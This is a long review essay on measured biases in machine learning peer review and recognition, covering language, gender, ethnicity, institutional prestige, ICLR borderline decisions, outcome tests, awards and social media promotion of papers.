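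*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviews at language-processing conferences are biased. Experts with access to the full papers labelled 529 review passages as biased or not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the language model that best matched their labels, then searched 15,645 reviews for bias.

The model flagged 100 of 676 reviews (14.8%) of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 45 of 12,125 reviews (0.4%) of papers on English. Of the 100, 71 contained negative comments and 31 contained unearned praise, such as welcoming work on a neglected language regardless of its methods. The rate for Chinese was 10.5%, so the problem also affects widely spoken languages. Of the negative passages the experts identified, 62% criticised authors for not covering more languages, although those authors had never claimed that their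 results would generalise.

The model wrongly flagged 18 of the 439 unbiased passages in the expert set, or 4%. A similar rate of false alarms would explain about a quarter of the 14.8%, but would still leave a very large difference from papers on English. It is less clear how much the comments matter, because Barkhordar and colleagues didn't estimate their effect on scores, and about 94% of the reviews were of papers accepted by conferences.

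### Non-native English in peer review

Double-blind review hides authors' names but not their English. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, studied 76,453 reviews of 20,827 submissions to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. They used the earliest institution in each author's profile to assign a country, then calculated the share of a paper's authors from countries whose students normally need an English test to enter Stanford. Their statistical model had this form:

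rating = constant + b × share of authors from these countries + controls + paper effect + error

Lepp and Smith controlled for the length of the review, the international mix of authors that year, and the reviewer's comments on other qualities, such as novelty and accuracy. The paper effect accounts for several reviews of the same paper. They fitted the model separately to reviews before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They also fitted versions that predict the number of sentences criticising clarity, and others that use the share of authors in Asia or China.

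| Share of authors from | b for rating, before | b for rating, after | b for criticism of clarity, before | b for criticism of clarity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries needing an English test | −0.042 | −0.026 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Asia | −0.038 | −0.015 | +0.026 | +0.005* |
| China | −0.031 | −0.003* | +0.021 | +0.007* |

An asterisk marks a value not significantly different from zero. Papers with more authors from these places received lower ratings and more criticism of their writing. The differences shrank after ChatGPT became available, and for China the difference in ratings nearly disappeared.

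The effects are small. The study reports ratings in standard deviations, each equal to 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. Before ChatGPT, a paper whose authors were all in Asia scored between 0.07 and 0.18 points lower than a similar paper with no authors there. The range is wide because it is unclear whether the study also reports the share of authors in Asia in standard deviations.

Lepp and Smith call these differences bias, but some of the papers may have been harder to read, in which case the criticism was accurate. The controls may also include mediators, since awkward English could lead a reviewer to think less of a paper's novelty. The researchers also cannot attribute the change after 2022 to authors' use of ChatGPT, since reviewers could use it too.

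Their interviews with 13 researchers whose first language isn't English, and one area chair, give better evidence that some reviewers judge authors by their English. Several said that missing plurals or wrong tenses led them to think an author was not a native speaker, and then to doubt the science. One Chinese researcher admitted grading papers more harshly when he believed their authors were in China. Since ChatGPT began correcting grammar, some reviewers have treated words like "delve" as the new sign of a non-native author. Because the interviewees were volunteers, the interviews can't show how common these reactions are.

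An experiment can separate language from content by giving reviewers versions of the same work that differ only in their English. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) describes one such study, from science generally, in which readers rated abstracts higher for scientific quality when the English sounded native. These ratings may also reflect reactions to the author's country. The American Society for Microbiology's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* reports that authors who seem to be native speakers can get better ratings, but that perceptions of their country's wealth may contribute, and that hiding authors' identities made the ratings equal.

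### Race and ethnicity

An author's name can suggest an ethnicity even when the paper is in fluent English and comes from a well-known American university. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020) found that journalists covering research mentioned scholars with Asian names less often than those with British-origin names. The result held with two ways of inferring ethnicity. But the study covers news stories about all sciences, and journalists may omit names for reasons that don't apply to citations, such as the difficulty of interviewing someone abroad.

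*Modeling observed gender imbalances in academic citation practices* (2022) notes that earlier work in several scientific fields found that minority scholars, as well as women, were under-cited. This evidence, too, is about science in general. In machine learning, *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that language models favoured white scholars when recommending important researchers, but a model's recommendations do not reliably show whom human authors cite.

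### Combined effects of gender and ethnicity

A Black woman's papers might do worse than the sum of the average effects of being a woman and being Black would predict. Suppose white men average 50 citations per paper, and white women and Black men both average 45. If the two effects simply add up, Black women would average 40. If they actually average 30, they face a further disadvantage of 10 citations that doesn't show up in either separate comparison. If Black women write only 10 of every 1,000 papers by women, this extra disadvantage would lower the average for all women by just 0.1 citations.

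Homophily could produce such an effect. If authors prefer to cite people of their own gender and ethnicity, Black women have very few potential citers who match them on both. The effects of gender and ethnicity could also partly cancel out. Many readers can't tell from a romanised Chinese name whether the author is a woman, so they might react to her ethnicity but not to her gender.

Small numbers make these effects hard to measure. In Lepp and Smith's data, an average of 0.38% of a paper's authors were in Africa and 0.35% were in South America. The African share is equivalent to about 80 of the 20,827 submissions. If women wrote a fifth of those, there would be only 16 papers to study. The standard deviation of citations at a top AI conference is probably more than twice the mean, but even at twice the mean, the standard error of an average over 16 papers would be half that average. At that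 same ratio, a shortfall of 6.3%, which Nakajima and colleagues found for papers with women as first and last author, would need about 4,000 papers to reach twice its standard error.

If a group made up 0.4% of the field and a tool wrongly assigned 1% of other authors to it, most of the people the tool placed in that group would not belong there.

Looking at first and last authors together divides the data further, since two genders and five ethnic groups make ten kinds of author and 100 combinations of first and last author. Researchers often merge ethnic groups to get larger samples. Even so, *Modeling observed gender imbalances* estimates that only 8.6% of its references had people of colour as both first and last author. Merging also assumes that readers treat, say, Chinese and Black authors alike, which a study would need to test. An experiment that assigns names to otherwise identical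 papers avoids the shortage of data, because researchers can give every group the same number of papers.

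## Acceptance decisions at equal review scores

Acceptance at a leading conference gives a paper an audience, so a paper unfairly rejected would later receive fewer citations. Tran and colleagues found a sharp divide between the citation rates of accepted and rejected ICLR 2020 submissions. The rank correlation between review scores and citation rates was 0.46 across all submissions, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. Some of the drop occurs because scores vary less within each group, but acceptance itself probably brings citations too.

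Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from ICLR, because it publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. Researchers have learned more from this evidence about the effect of authors' institutions than about the effect of gender.

### When reviewers can see the authors

The best-known experiment on author identity in computer science took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers in half. One half could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review), and the other could not (double-blind review). Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each half.

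The researchers then estimated how the authors' attributes changed a single-blind reviewer's odds of recommending acceptance for papers that the double-blind reviewers had rated equally. The odds are the chance that the reviewer recommends acceptance divided by the chance that they don't.

| Attribute of the paper | Odds multiplied by | A 30% chance would become | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% | 0.002 |
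| A famous author | 1.63 | 41% | 0.027 |
| A top-50 university | 1.58 | 40% | 0.012 |
| At least one female author | 0.78 | 25% | 0.16 |

Tomkins and colleagues counted an author as famous if they had at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 papers overall. The estimate for women is consistent with effects ranging from a 45% cut in the odds to a 10% increase. The measure is also crude, since 44% of the papers had at least one female author. When Tomkins and colleagues combined the estimate with results from six earlier experiments, the overall disadvantage for women was statistically significant.

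The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured effects on scores, not final decisions. Reviewers also bid for papers, and those who could see authors' names favoured papers from top universities and companies. The same paper may therefore have had different kinds of reviewers in the two halves of the experiment.

Another weakness is that the experiment measured quality using two double-blind reviewers, and such pairs had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors' papers were better in ways that these two reviewers missed, other reviewers might have rated them higher even without seeing the names. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

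### ICLR's switch to double-blind review

ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, studied 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020. They ranked each year's papers by their authors' average citations and divided them into thirds. Between 2017 and 2018, the average rating of the most prestigious third fell significantly, while the other two thirds showed no significant change. Nothing comparable happened between 2018 and 2019, when the rule stayed the same.

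Acceptance rates didn't change significantly in any third. Sun and colleagues suggest that many papers by prestigious authors were good enough to be accepted even without the extra points.

Most of the association between prestige and ratings remained after the switch to double-blind review. In 2017, before the switch, the predicted rating for the least prestigious paper was 0.92 points below that for the most prestigious one, on a ten-point scale. After the switch, the difference was 0.82 points. Prestigious authors may have written better papers, or reviewers may still have known who wrote them.

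The team also found that papers rejected in 2018 collected fewer citations over two years than papers rejected in 2017. They take this as a sign that double-blind reviewers were better at identifying weak papers. But authors also changed when they put their papers online. In 2017, 12% of papers first appeared online after the decision, compared with 55% in 2018. The researchers acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the new rule from other changes. Their comparison also didn't examine gender.

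Reviewers identify authors despite blinding at varying rates. According to Shah, slightly more than half of the submissions to NeurIPS 2019 were on arXiv, and 21% of those, or about 11% of all submissions, had been seen by at least one reviewer. At two leading conferences, over a third of reviewers searched online for a paper they were reviewing. When three conferences asked reviewers to guess the authors, 14–30% of reviews contained a guess, and 72–85% of those guesses named at least one author correctly.

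Shah also studied whether reviewers change their reviews after learning the authors' names. At ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, reviewers saw the names only after submitting a first review, which they could then change. Among 451 reviews whose writers had not yet seen anyone else's opinion of the paper, only 32 overall scores changed, and the changes had no clear relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers seem to rarely revise a judgment they have already written down. However, names could still influence a first impression, and these reviewers knew that the organisers would analyse their changes.

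### Women's acceptance rates at ICLR 2020

Two years after the switch, papers with a female first author had an acceptance rate of 23.5% at ICLR, compared with 27.1% for papers with a male first author. Tran and colleagues present this as evidence of a gender gap, but it is weak evidence. Their percentages imply that about 64 of 272 papers by women and 580 of 2,144 papers by men got in. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by the standard error it would have if both groups had the same true rate, here 26.7%:

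z = (0.2705 − 0.2353) ÷ √[0.267 × 0.733 × (1/272 + 1/2,144)] ≈ 1.24

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points lower for women to 2 points higher.

Papers by women also had a slightly lower average score, 4.06 compared with 4.21, though this difference could again be due to chance (p = 0.085). Differences in research topic don't explain the lower acceptance rate. Among papers with an identifiable topic, the rate was 22.1% for women and 27.6% for men. If women's papers had been accepted at the men's rate within each topic, women's overall rate would have been 27.8%.

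Tran and colleagues found no significant effect of the first author's gender on the decision at equal average scores. Their estimate for women equals a loss of 0.04 points of average score, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.26 to a gain of 0.17. The result gives no sign that area chairs added to any disadvantage, but because the comparison holds scores constant, it would not detect bias in the scores themselves.

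If the acceptance gap of 3.5 points were real, and accepted papers averaged 30 more citations than rejected ones, papers by women would receive about one fewer citation on average because of the gap. This would add to the 6.3% shortfall that Nakajima and colleagues found among papers from venues of the same rank.

At equal review scores, papers from the ten highest-ranked universities were more likely to be accepted than papers from elsewhere, an advantage equivalent to 0.15 points in average score. Most of this advantage came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. Papers from these three gained the equivalent of another 0.67 points if they were visible on arXiv during the review period, while papers from other universities gained little from being visible there.

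However, Tran and colleagues singled out the three universities because they had the clearest results, and choosing cases this way tends to exaggerate an effect. Favouritism towards famous names also wouldn't explain why papers from Google and DeepMind received no advantage, or why papers from Microsoft did worse than others with the same scores.

### Bias, or quality that the scores missed?

An area chair who accepts only one of two papers with equal scores may be favouring its authors, or may have noticed something that the scores don't show. For example, reviewers might give both papers an average of 5.5, but describe a missing experiment in one and a mistake in the central idea of the other. The missing experiment is easier to fix. If papers from top universities more often have fixable problems, they will be accepted more often at equal scores even if area chairs are unbiased.

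Comparing acceptance rates at equal scores is a **benchmark test**, which is its main weakness. An **outcome test** instead compares how papers fare after the decision. If area chairs accept only exceptionally good papers by women, those papers should later do better than accepted papers by men. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test for bank lending, where a higher repayment rate among minority borrowers would suggest that banks had been stricter with them.

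The outcome test can also mislead. Suppose an area chair accepts every paper with a quality above 50. One group submits papers of quality 60 and 90, and another submits papers of quality 55 and 65. All four are accepted, but the first group's papers average 75 and the second group's average 60. Someone applying the outcome test would infer that the first group faced a higher threshold, although it was 50 for both groups.

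The error arises because the bar affects only the weakest accepted papers, while the average also includes papers far above it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that this can produce misleading results in practice.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that the two tests are more reliable together. Suppose the groups in the example also submit some weaker papers.

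| Group | Quality of papers submitted | Bar | Acceptance rate | Average quality of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 45, 60, 90 | 50 | 67% | 75 |
| Second group, same bar | 30, 40, 55, 65 | 50 | 50% | 60 |
| Second group, higher bar | 30, 40, 55, 65 | 60 | 25% | 65 |

If one group's papers are generally better and both groups face the same bar, that group will have both a higher acceptance rate and better accepted papers. The outcome test, which compares the quality of accepted papers, then suggests discrimination against that group. The benchmark test, which compares acceptance rates, suggests discrimination against the other group, so no conclusion follows. But a group with better accepted papers and a lower acceptance rate must have faced a higher bar, because under a shared bar the group with better papers would also have the higher acceptance rate.

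The last row shows that the combined test can miss real discrimination. The second group faces a higher bar, but its accepted papers still average 65, below the first group's 75. The two tests again give conflicting results, so a negative result from the combined test doesn't show that both groups received equal treatment.

The proof also depends on the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that as estimated quality rises, one group's share of the papers must only rise or only fall. This can fail if one group's papers vary much more in quality. For example, one group might submit papers with estimated quality of 45, 55, 55 and 60, and another group papers of 20, 30, 80 and 90. If both groups face a bar of 50, three of the first group's papers are accepted, averaging 57, and two of the second group's, averaging 85. Both tests then wrongly indicate that the second group faced a higher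 bar. Gaebler and Goel found that the property held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing, but they didn't test it in peer review.

### Borderline papers at ICLR, 2019 to 2026

The largest study of area chairs' decisions in machine learning uses both tests. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, began with 31,711 submissions to ICLR from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they estimated the average score at which acceptance and rejection were equally likely, and kept papers within half a standard deviation of it. This left 10,416 borderline papers, of which 47% were accepted. They split the papers in half to check whether results from one half recurred in the other, and later repeated the acceptance analysis on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026.

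The table shows the differences in acceptance rates at equal scores, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are p-values from a permutation test.

| Borderline papers with | First half | Second half | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No author at a top-25 institution | −0.5 (0.67) | −1.6 (0.20) | −2.8 (0.03) |
| A non-Western or less wealthy country | +0.7 (0.57) | +0.2 (0.90) | −1.5 (0.23) |
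| At least one author with a woman's name | +2.6 (0.03) | −0.6 (0.61) | No clear gap (0.30) |

The country comparison uses the category "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and the second row covers papers from all other countries.

In the permutation test, Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the labels among papers from the same year 9,999 times and counted how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appeared by chance. For prestige, this happened in 67% of shuffles in the first half and 20% in the second. The prestige gap was significant in both halves under conventional tests, but those tests treat each year as one cluster of related papers, and there were too few years for them to be reliable.

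The 2026 result is the best evidence that the prestige gap is real, because the team finalized its methods before collecting those papers. The evidence is only moderately strong, however. Multiplying the p-value by three, a strict correction for testing three attributes, would raise it from 0.03 to about 0.10.

Ibrahim and colleagues' numbers don't fully support their conclusion that the disparity arises in the area chair's decision and not in the reviewers' scores. Without adjusting for scores, papers with no top-25 author had acceptance rates 1.7 points lower in the first half and 3.2 points lower in the second. Adjusting for scores reduced these gaps to 0.5 and 1.6 points, so small differences in scores account for half or more of the original disparity. The scores of these papers were only about 0.02 standard deviations lower, but even a difference that small matters because the chance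 of acceptance rises from 12% to 86% across the borderline range.

The gap also has only a small effect on overall acceptance rates. Borderline papers made up 38% of those eligible for the analysis, so a gap of 1.6 points among them lowers a group's overall acceptance rate by about 0.6 points. But most researchers submit papers many times, and *The present and future of peer review* notes that small biases can accumulate across many decisions.

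### The difference that a preprint makes

Among borderline papers with a preprint on arXiv before the decision, those without a top-25 author had an acceptance rate 3.4 points lower at equal scores, compared with a gap of 0.2 points among papers without such a preprint. Similarly, the acceptance rate for papers from non-WEIRD countries was 2.6 points lower with a preprint but 1.8 points higher without one. For papers with female authors, it was 0.5 points higher with a preprint and 0.6 points higher without one, so visibility seems to have made no difference.

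One would expect this if area chairs recognise some authors and give prestigious ones the benefit of the doubt. Tran and colleagues' ICLR 2020 result points in the same direction and comes from different papers, since Ibrahim and colleagues had no institution data before 2021.

The preprint comparison is uncertain evidence because authors decide whether to post a preprint, and those at top universities may be more likely to post their strongest work. The comparison also wasn't one of the team's planned main tests, and the team doesn't know which preprints the area chairs had seen.

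A gap this large is hard to explain by recognition alone. At NeurIPS 2019, 21% of preprints had been seen by at least one reviewer. If area chairs had seen the same share, the gap among those papers would need to be about 15 points to produce an average of 3.4. Either area chairs learn authors' names more often than this, perhaps by searching or from reviewers' comments, or papers with preprints differ in other ways.

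### How the papers fared afterwards

Ibrahim and colleagues then used outcome tests to look for signs that area chairs held some groups of authors to a higher standard. If area chairs had done this to a group, its accepted papers should have done better than other accepted papers with the same scores, and likewise for its rejected papers. For accepted papers, the researchers measured citations, two kinds of novelty, and disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the earlier work it built on. For rejected papers, they added the rank of the venue that eventually published them. With three author attributes, this made 27 tests.

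No group with a significant outcome advantage in any of the 27 tests also had a lower acceptance rate. Accepted papers without a top-25 author received 0.07 standard deviations fewer citations than other accepted papers with equal scores, and the shortfall among rejected papers was 0.10. Accepted papers from non-WEIRD countries received slightly more citations, which alone would suggest a higher bar, but papers from these countries were no less likely to be accepted.

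The results for gender are inconclusive. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those with female authors received about 0.04 standard deviations more citations, as would be expected if they faced a higher bar for acceptance. But the main method gave no usable margin of error for either figure. An alternative method gave a p-value of 0.017 for accepted papers, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The acceptance gap also changed direction between the two halves of the data, so there was no stable disadvantage in acceptance for the citation results to corroborate.

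The gender comparison is also a weak test of bias against women as lead authors. It treats a paper with one woman among ten authors the same as a paper written entirely by women. The team inferred gender from names and hasn't yet corrected for the errors this introduces. The acceptance estimates could typically be off by nearly 4 points either way, so the study could have missed a real disadvantage of 2 or 3 points.

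Citations are a poor measure of quality for an outcome test because prestige can attract them. If papers from less prestigious institutions faced a higher bar but readers also cited them less than they deserved, the two effects could cancel out, and the test would not detect the higher bar. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, which may remove only part of this problem. An outcome test for women has the same weakness if readers under-cite women's papers.

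In economics, an outcome test did find signs that women were held to a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Card and colleagues in which papers by women received about a quarter more citations than similar papers by men with the same referee assessments. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an audit of 145 journals that found no comparable penalty for women, so the economics result may not apply to other fields.

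### A study that found the opposite

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, found that ICLR area chairs accepted borderline papers from high-ranking institutions slightly less often than similar papers from lower-ranking ones. Across 1,585 matched pairs, area chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from high-ranking institutions and 53.7% of the others. Only the paper from the high-ranking institution was accepted in 178 pairs, and only the other paper in 218, which gives an odds ratio of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00).

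The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years with data on institutions | 2021–2026 | 2017–2022 |
| Borderline papers | Within half a standard deviation of the year's acceptance threshold | Average score between 5 and 7 |
| Ranking of institutions | A ranking of computer science departments | Number of papers accepted at ICLR so far |
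| Prestigious papers | At least one author at a top-25 institution | Authors' average institution rank in the top 30% of borderline papers |
| Held constant | Average score, field, length and year | Individual scores, tone of reviews, topic, year and other features |
| Acceptance of prestigious papers | 0.5 to 2.8 points higher | 2.5 points lower |

Different definitions of prestige may explain much of the disagreement. A paper by one author at MIT and four at a little-known university is prestigious under the first definition but might not be under the second, which averages all the authors' institutions. The definitions differ even more on company laboratories. Ibrahim and colleagues count a paper written entirely at Google or Microsoft as not prestigious, because the department ranking they use excludes companies. Chen and colleagues rank institutions by their ICLR papers, which would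 put large company laboratories near the top.

If area chairs were stricter with papers from companies, this alone could produce both results by lowering the acceptance rate of the less prestigious group in one study and of the more prestigious group in the other. The penalty for Microsoft papers at ICLR 2020 is consistent with this, but the lack of a penalty for Google and DeepMind papers is not. Neither study reports results for companies separately.

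The years could also matter. The earlier study includes 2017, when reviewers could see authors' names, and the later one includes years in which some reviewers used language models. But for 2021, Ibrahim and colleagues found that 55.7% of borderline papers with a top-25 author were accepted, compared with 45.2% of the rest, before adjusting for scores. About a quarter of the prestigious papers in the study by Chen and colleagues also came from that year, so different years are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

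Even within one study, the result depends on how prestige is defined. When Ibrahim and colleagues counted only the top ten institutions as prestigious, the gap nearly vanished. When they divided institutions into three groups, those ranked 11th to 25th had an advantage of 1.7 points over lower-ranked ones, but the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5 points. If area chairs were responding to famous names, the most famous universities should have gained the most. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, a study of computer systems conferences, notes that even controlled experiments have reached incompatible conclusions depending on their data and methods.

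Chance is also a plausible explanation. The matched study's confidence interval just reaches an odds ratio of 1 (no difference), and a stricter version with 1,051 pairs gave an interval from 0.64 to 1.07. In the later study's permutation test, the gap was not distinguishable from chance until 2026. Together, the two studies suggest that an institution's prestige changes the chance of acceptance by at most a few percentage points for borderline papers with equal scores, but the direction is uncertain.

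### Is an accurate guess still unfair?

Area chairs could favour prestigious authors while holding every paper to the same standard. Suppose a chair accepts papers that have at least a 50% chance of being good, and two papers each seem to have a 48% chance. The chair then recognises that one comes from a university whose borderline papers usually turn out slightly better than average, raises its estimate to 52%, and accepts only that paper. This is **statistical discrimination**, which means judging a paper partly by what is typical of its authors' group.

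If the chair's estimates are accurate, an outcome test will find no difference between the groups, because the weakest accepted papers from each are equally likely to be good. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the prestige gap appeared mainly among papers with preprints, yet there was no sign of a higher bar. They have no direct evidence that any area chair reasoned this way, or that such estimates would be accurate.

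Some researchers defend the use of authors' identities. Shah lists several of their arguments, including that a good track record can justify more confidence in a proof that is hard to check, and that a history of bad science can justify more scrutiny. These arguments are strongest when the information is about the author's own work. A mathematician's past proofs are evidence about that person's care, whereas a university's rank or the gender suggested by a name is only evidence about a group. Even using a personal track record puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

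The guess may also be accurate only because of earlier advantages. If area chairs accept more papers from famous universities, and acceptance brings citations, those papers will have more citations when someone checks whether the chairs were right. This could let two groups with equally good papers keep different reputations indefinitely.

Even when a guess is right on average, particular people bear the consequences of its uncertainty. In the example, the second paper's author loses a place because of how other people's papers turned out, which the author could not control. Other institutions sometimes forbid this kind of reasoning even when it might be efficient. Simoiu and colleagues point out, for example, that American police officers generally may not use a driver's race in deciding whether to search a car, even if that would make searches more successful.

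A simpler objection to using authors' identities at a conference with double-blind review is that the organisers have told authors their identities won't count. Using them is unfair to those who relied on this, even if the guess is accurate. However, ICLR allows preprints, so an area chair may learn who wrote a paper by accident. An author at a little-known university then has to choose between staying anonymous and showing the work to other researchers months earlier, while an author at a famous one may benefit from both the earlier exposure and being recognised. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that requiring preprints to be anonymous during review would help show whether area chairs are responding to the paper or to its authors.

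## Awards, social media and language models as sources of recognition

Researchers can earn recognition beyond acceptance and citations. Committees give prizes to a few papers, organisers choose speakers, colleagues decide which co-author deserves the credit, and people with large online followings recommend papers. Language models now recommend papers too, and help reviewers assess them.

### Awards and talks

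Nobody seems to have published a gender breakdown of best-paper awards, test-of-time awards or oral presentations at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or ACL, the leading language-processing conference. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) compares the author and citation counts of orals, spotlights, posters and rejected papers. Researchers could compare these groups by gender too, though inferring gender from names would introduce the usual errors.

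A count of best-paper awards by gender would have to compare the winners with the papers the conference accepted that year, since only those could have won. Women are about 28% of leading American AI authors and inventors, but counts by Tran and colleagues imply that only about 10% of accepted papers at ICLR 2020 had a woman as first author. If women had won 10% of the awards there, comparing that share with the 28% would suggest severe bias, even though it matched their share of accepted papers.

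The right benchmark also depends on the subject and the conference. Ding and colleagues put women at 15.6% of researchers in computer vision and 27% in language processing. Frachtenberg and Kaner (2022), in *Underrepresentation of women in computer systems research*, found that women were about 10% of researchers in computer systems and 16% in the rest of computer science. Gomez, Porcaro and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, examined the gender, country and institution of authors and found lower diversity at NeurIPS and ICML than at other AI conferences.

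When people have to request a talk, success rates should be compared among those who asked. *Socio-demographic study of the exoplanet direct imaging community* (2020) surveyed participants at a 2019 astronomy conference. Similar shares of men (78%) and women (76%) had asked to speak. Of those who asked, 41% of men and 48% of women got a talk, a difference within the margin of error.

Best-paper awards are too rare for one year's results to show much. ICML 2026 gave two outstanding paper awards and five honourable mentions in its main track. If women are first authors of 10% of eligible papers and gender makes no difference, there is a 48% chance that all seven go to papers with male first authors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a committee that gave women half their expected share, a study would need about 240 awards, or 34 years' worth at that rate. Orals are more common, with 77 at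 NeurIPS in 2025, so just over three years of them would be enough if the study could classify every first author's gender.

Authors' names could have influenced some stages of the ICML 2026 awards selection more than others. The program chairs used reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations to pick 53 candidates, then cut the list to 22 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). An 11-member committee read anonymised versions of those 22 and chose the winners. The chairs mention anonymised papers only for the committee, so they may have seen authors' names while drawing up the shortlist. Committee members could also have recognised papers they had seen on arXiv.

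Test-of-time awards depend more directly on citations. For the ICML 2026 award, the organiser considered every paper accepted in 2016, shortlisted eight based on citations and scholarly reputation, and consulted leading researchers. The winner at NeurIPS 2025 had more than 56,700 citations, according to NeurIPS. If readers under-cite women's papers, fewer of them will reach such a shortlist, even if the judges are fair. A study that compared winners only with other highly cited papers would miss this effect, because citations mediate any such effect of gender on the award.

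The closest evidence from computing concerns career honours. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced 68 Fellows in January 2024, of whom 13 (19%) were women, according to ACM-W's *ACM Names 13 Women as Fellows for Contributions to Computing*. ACM (2026) announced 71 Fellows in January 2026, and ACM-W lists 13 women among them (18%). Delfin (2025) reports that, as of March 2025, three of the more than 70 recipients of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, were women.

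These shares are hard to interpret because career honours go to people who entered the field decades ago. *Gender in 30 Years of IEEE Visualization* (Tovanich, Dragicevic and Isenberg, 2021) found that women were 9% of authors in that conference's first five years and 22% in its most recent five. A share of 18% could therefore be lower than women's share of today's authors but still higher than their share of the researchers who have had time to build a long record.

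Only scattered counts are available for invited talks. Speakerinnen, a site that tracks the gender balance of events, lists four women among 14 speakers at NeurIPS 2017. A journalist at the South China Morning Post checked 21 AI events held in Asia in 2023 and 2024. Only the 2023 meeting of IJCAI, a general AI conference, came close to equal numbers, with five women and four men as invited speakers. Organisers can deliberately balance a list of nine people, so invited talks may follow a different pattern from awards.

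### Credit within a team

Most prizes go to papers with several authors, so a count of awards by gender needs a rule for how to count teams. The two outstanding papers at ICML 2026 had 11 and four authors. If 20% of authors are women and teams form at random, 91% of 11-author papers will have at least one woman, compared with 59% of four-author papers. Counting prizes for papers with at least one female author would therefore make women look more successful whenever large teams won.

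Counting only first or last authors avoids this problem but ignores middle authors. Tovanich and colleagues found that women at the visualisation conference were less likely than men to be last authors and more likely to be middle authors. In Mohammad's data on language processing, women were about 29% of first authors and 25% of last authors. Some of this difference arises because last authors tend to be more senior, and fewer women entered the field in earlier decades.

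Author positions also don't show how colleagues later divide the credit for a paper. If a man and a woman contribute equally to a prize-winning paper and only he is invited to speak about it, she gets less recognition even though they share the paper's citations and awards. Measuring this would require tracking co-authors' later invitations, job offers and prizes, and comparing people who had similar roles and records when the paper came out.

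### Two accounts that many researchers follow

Thousands of new papers appear each month, so many researchers rely on others to point out what is worth reading. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied Aran Komatsuzaki and a person known as AK, both of whom post about new AI papers to large audiences on X (formerly Twitter). They usually share papers before peer review. Half of the posts appeared within 24 hours of the preprint and 95% within a week.

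The team matched each shared paper to one that neither had shared. The two papers had the same year, venue and open-access status. They also fell in the same bands for number of authors and for the citations and h-index of both the first author and the most prominent author. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Among papers that met these conditions, the team chose matches with similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a language model.

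| Papers shared by | Matched pairs | Median citations, shared | Median citations, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

The median citation counts of shared papers were 1.7 and 2.6 times those of the papers they were paired with. In the 939 pairs where Weissburg and colleagues had review scores for both papers, the scores didn't differ significantly, which they take as evidence that the papers were of equal quality.

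The team then tried to estimate how much of the difference the posts had caused. Shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half by citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The team subtracted the corresponding differences in review scores from these figures, since a post that appears after a paper is finished shouldn't improve the paper. The estimates shrank but remained significant.

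This adjustment probably removes too little. Among accepted posters at ICLR 2020, review scores were only weakly related to citations, so the scores don't capture much of what makes a paper popular. Someone good at spotting useful tools would share papers that were going to be cited anyway. Weissburg and colleagues also mention randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, although those trials didn't test accounts with this kind of following in AI.

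Among papers whose first author's gender a program could infer from names, photos and other online data, men were first authors on 80% of those AK shared and 81% of those Komatsuzaki shared. Weissburg and colleagues compared this with American computing, where men earned 77% of PhDs and made up 76% of faculty in 2021–22. The unshared papers in the matched pairs would be a better comparison, but the team doesn't report the gender mix of their first authors. In Ding and colleagues' sample of papers by AI scholars, men were first authors on 78%, so the two accounts seem to have shared women's papers roughly in proportion to their number.

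A small difference in sharing would have little effect on the average citation gap. Suppose women are first authors of 2,200 of 10,000 papers, and an account shares 1,000 papers, 200 of them by women. It shares 9.1% of women's papers and 10.3% of men's. If each post adds ten citations, men's papers gain on average about 0.12 more citations than women's.

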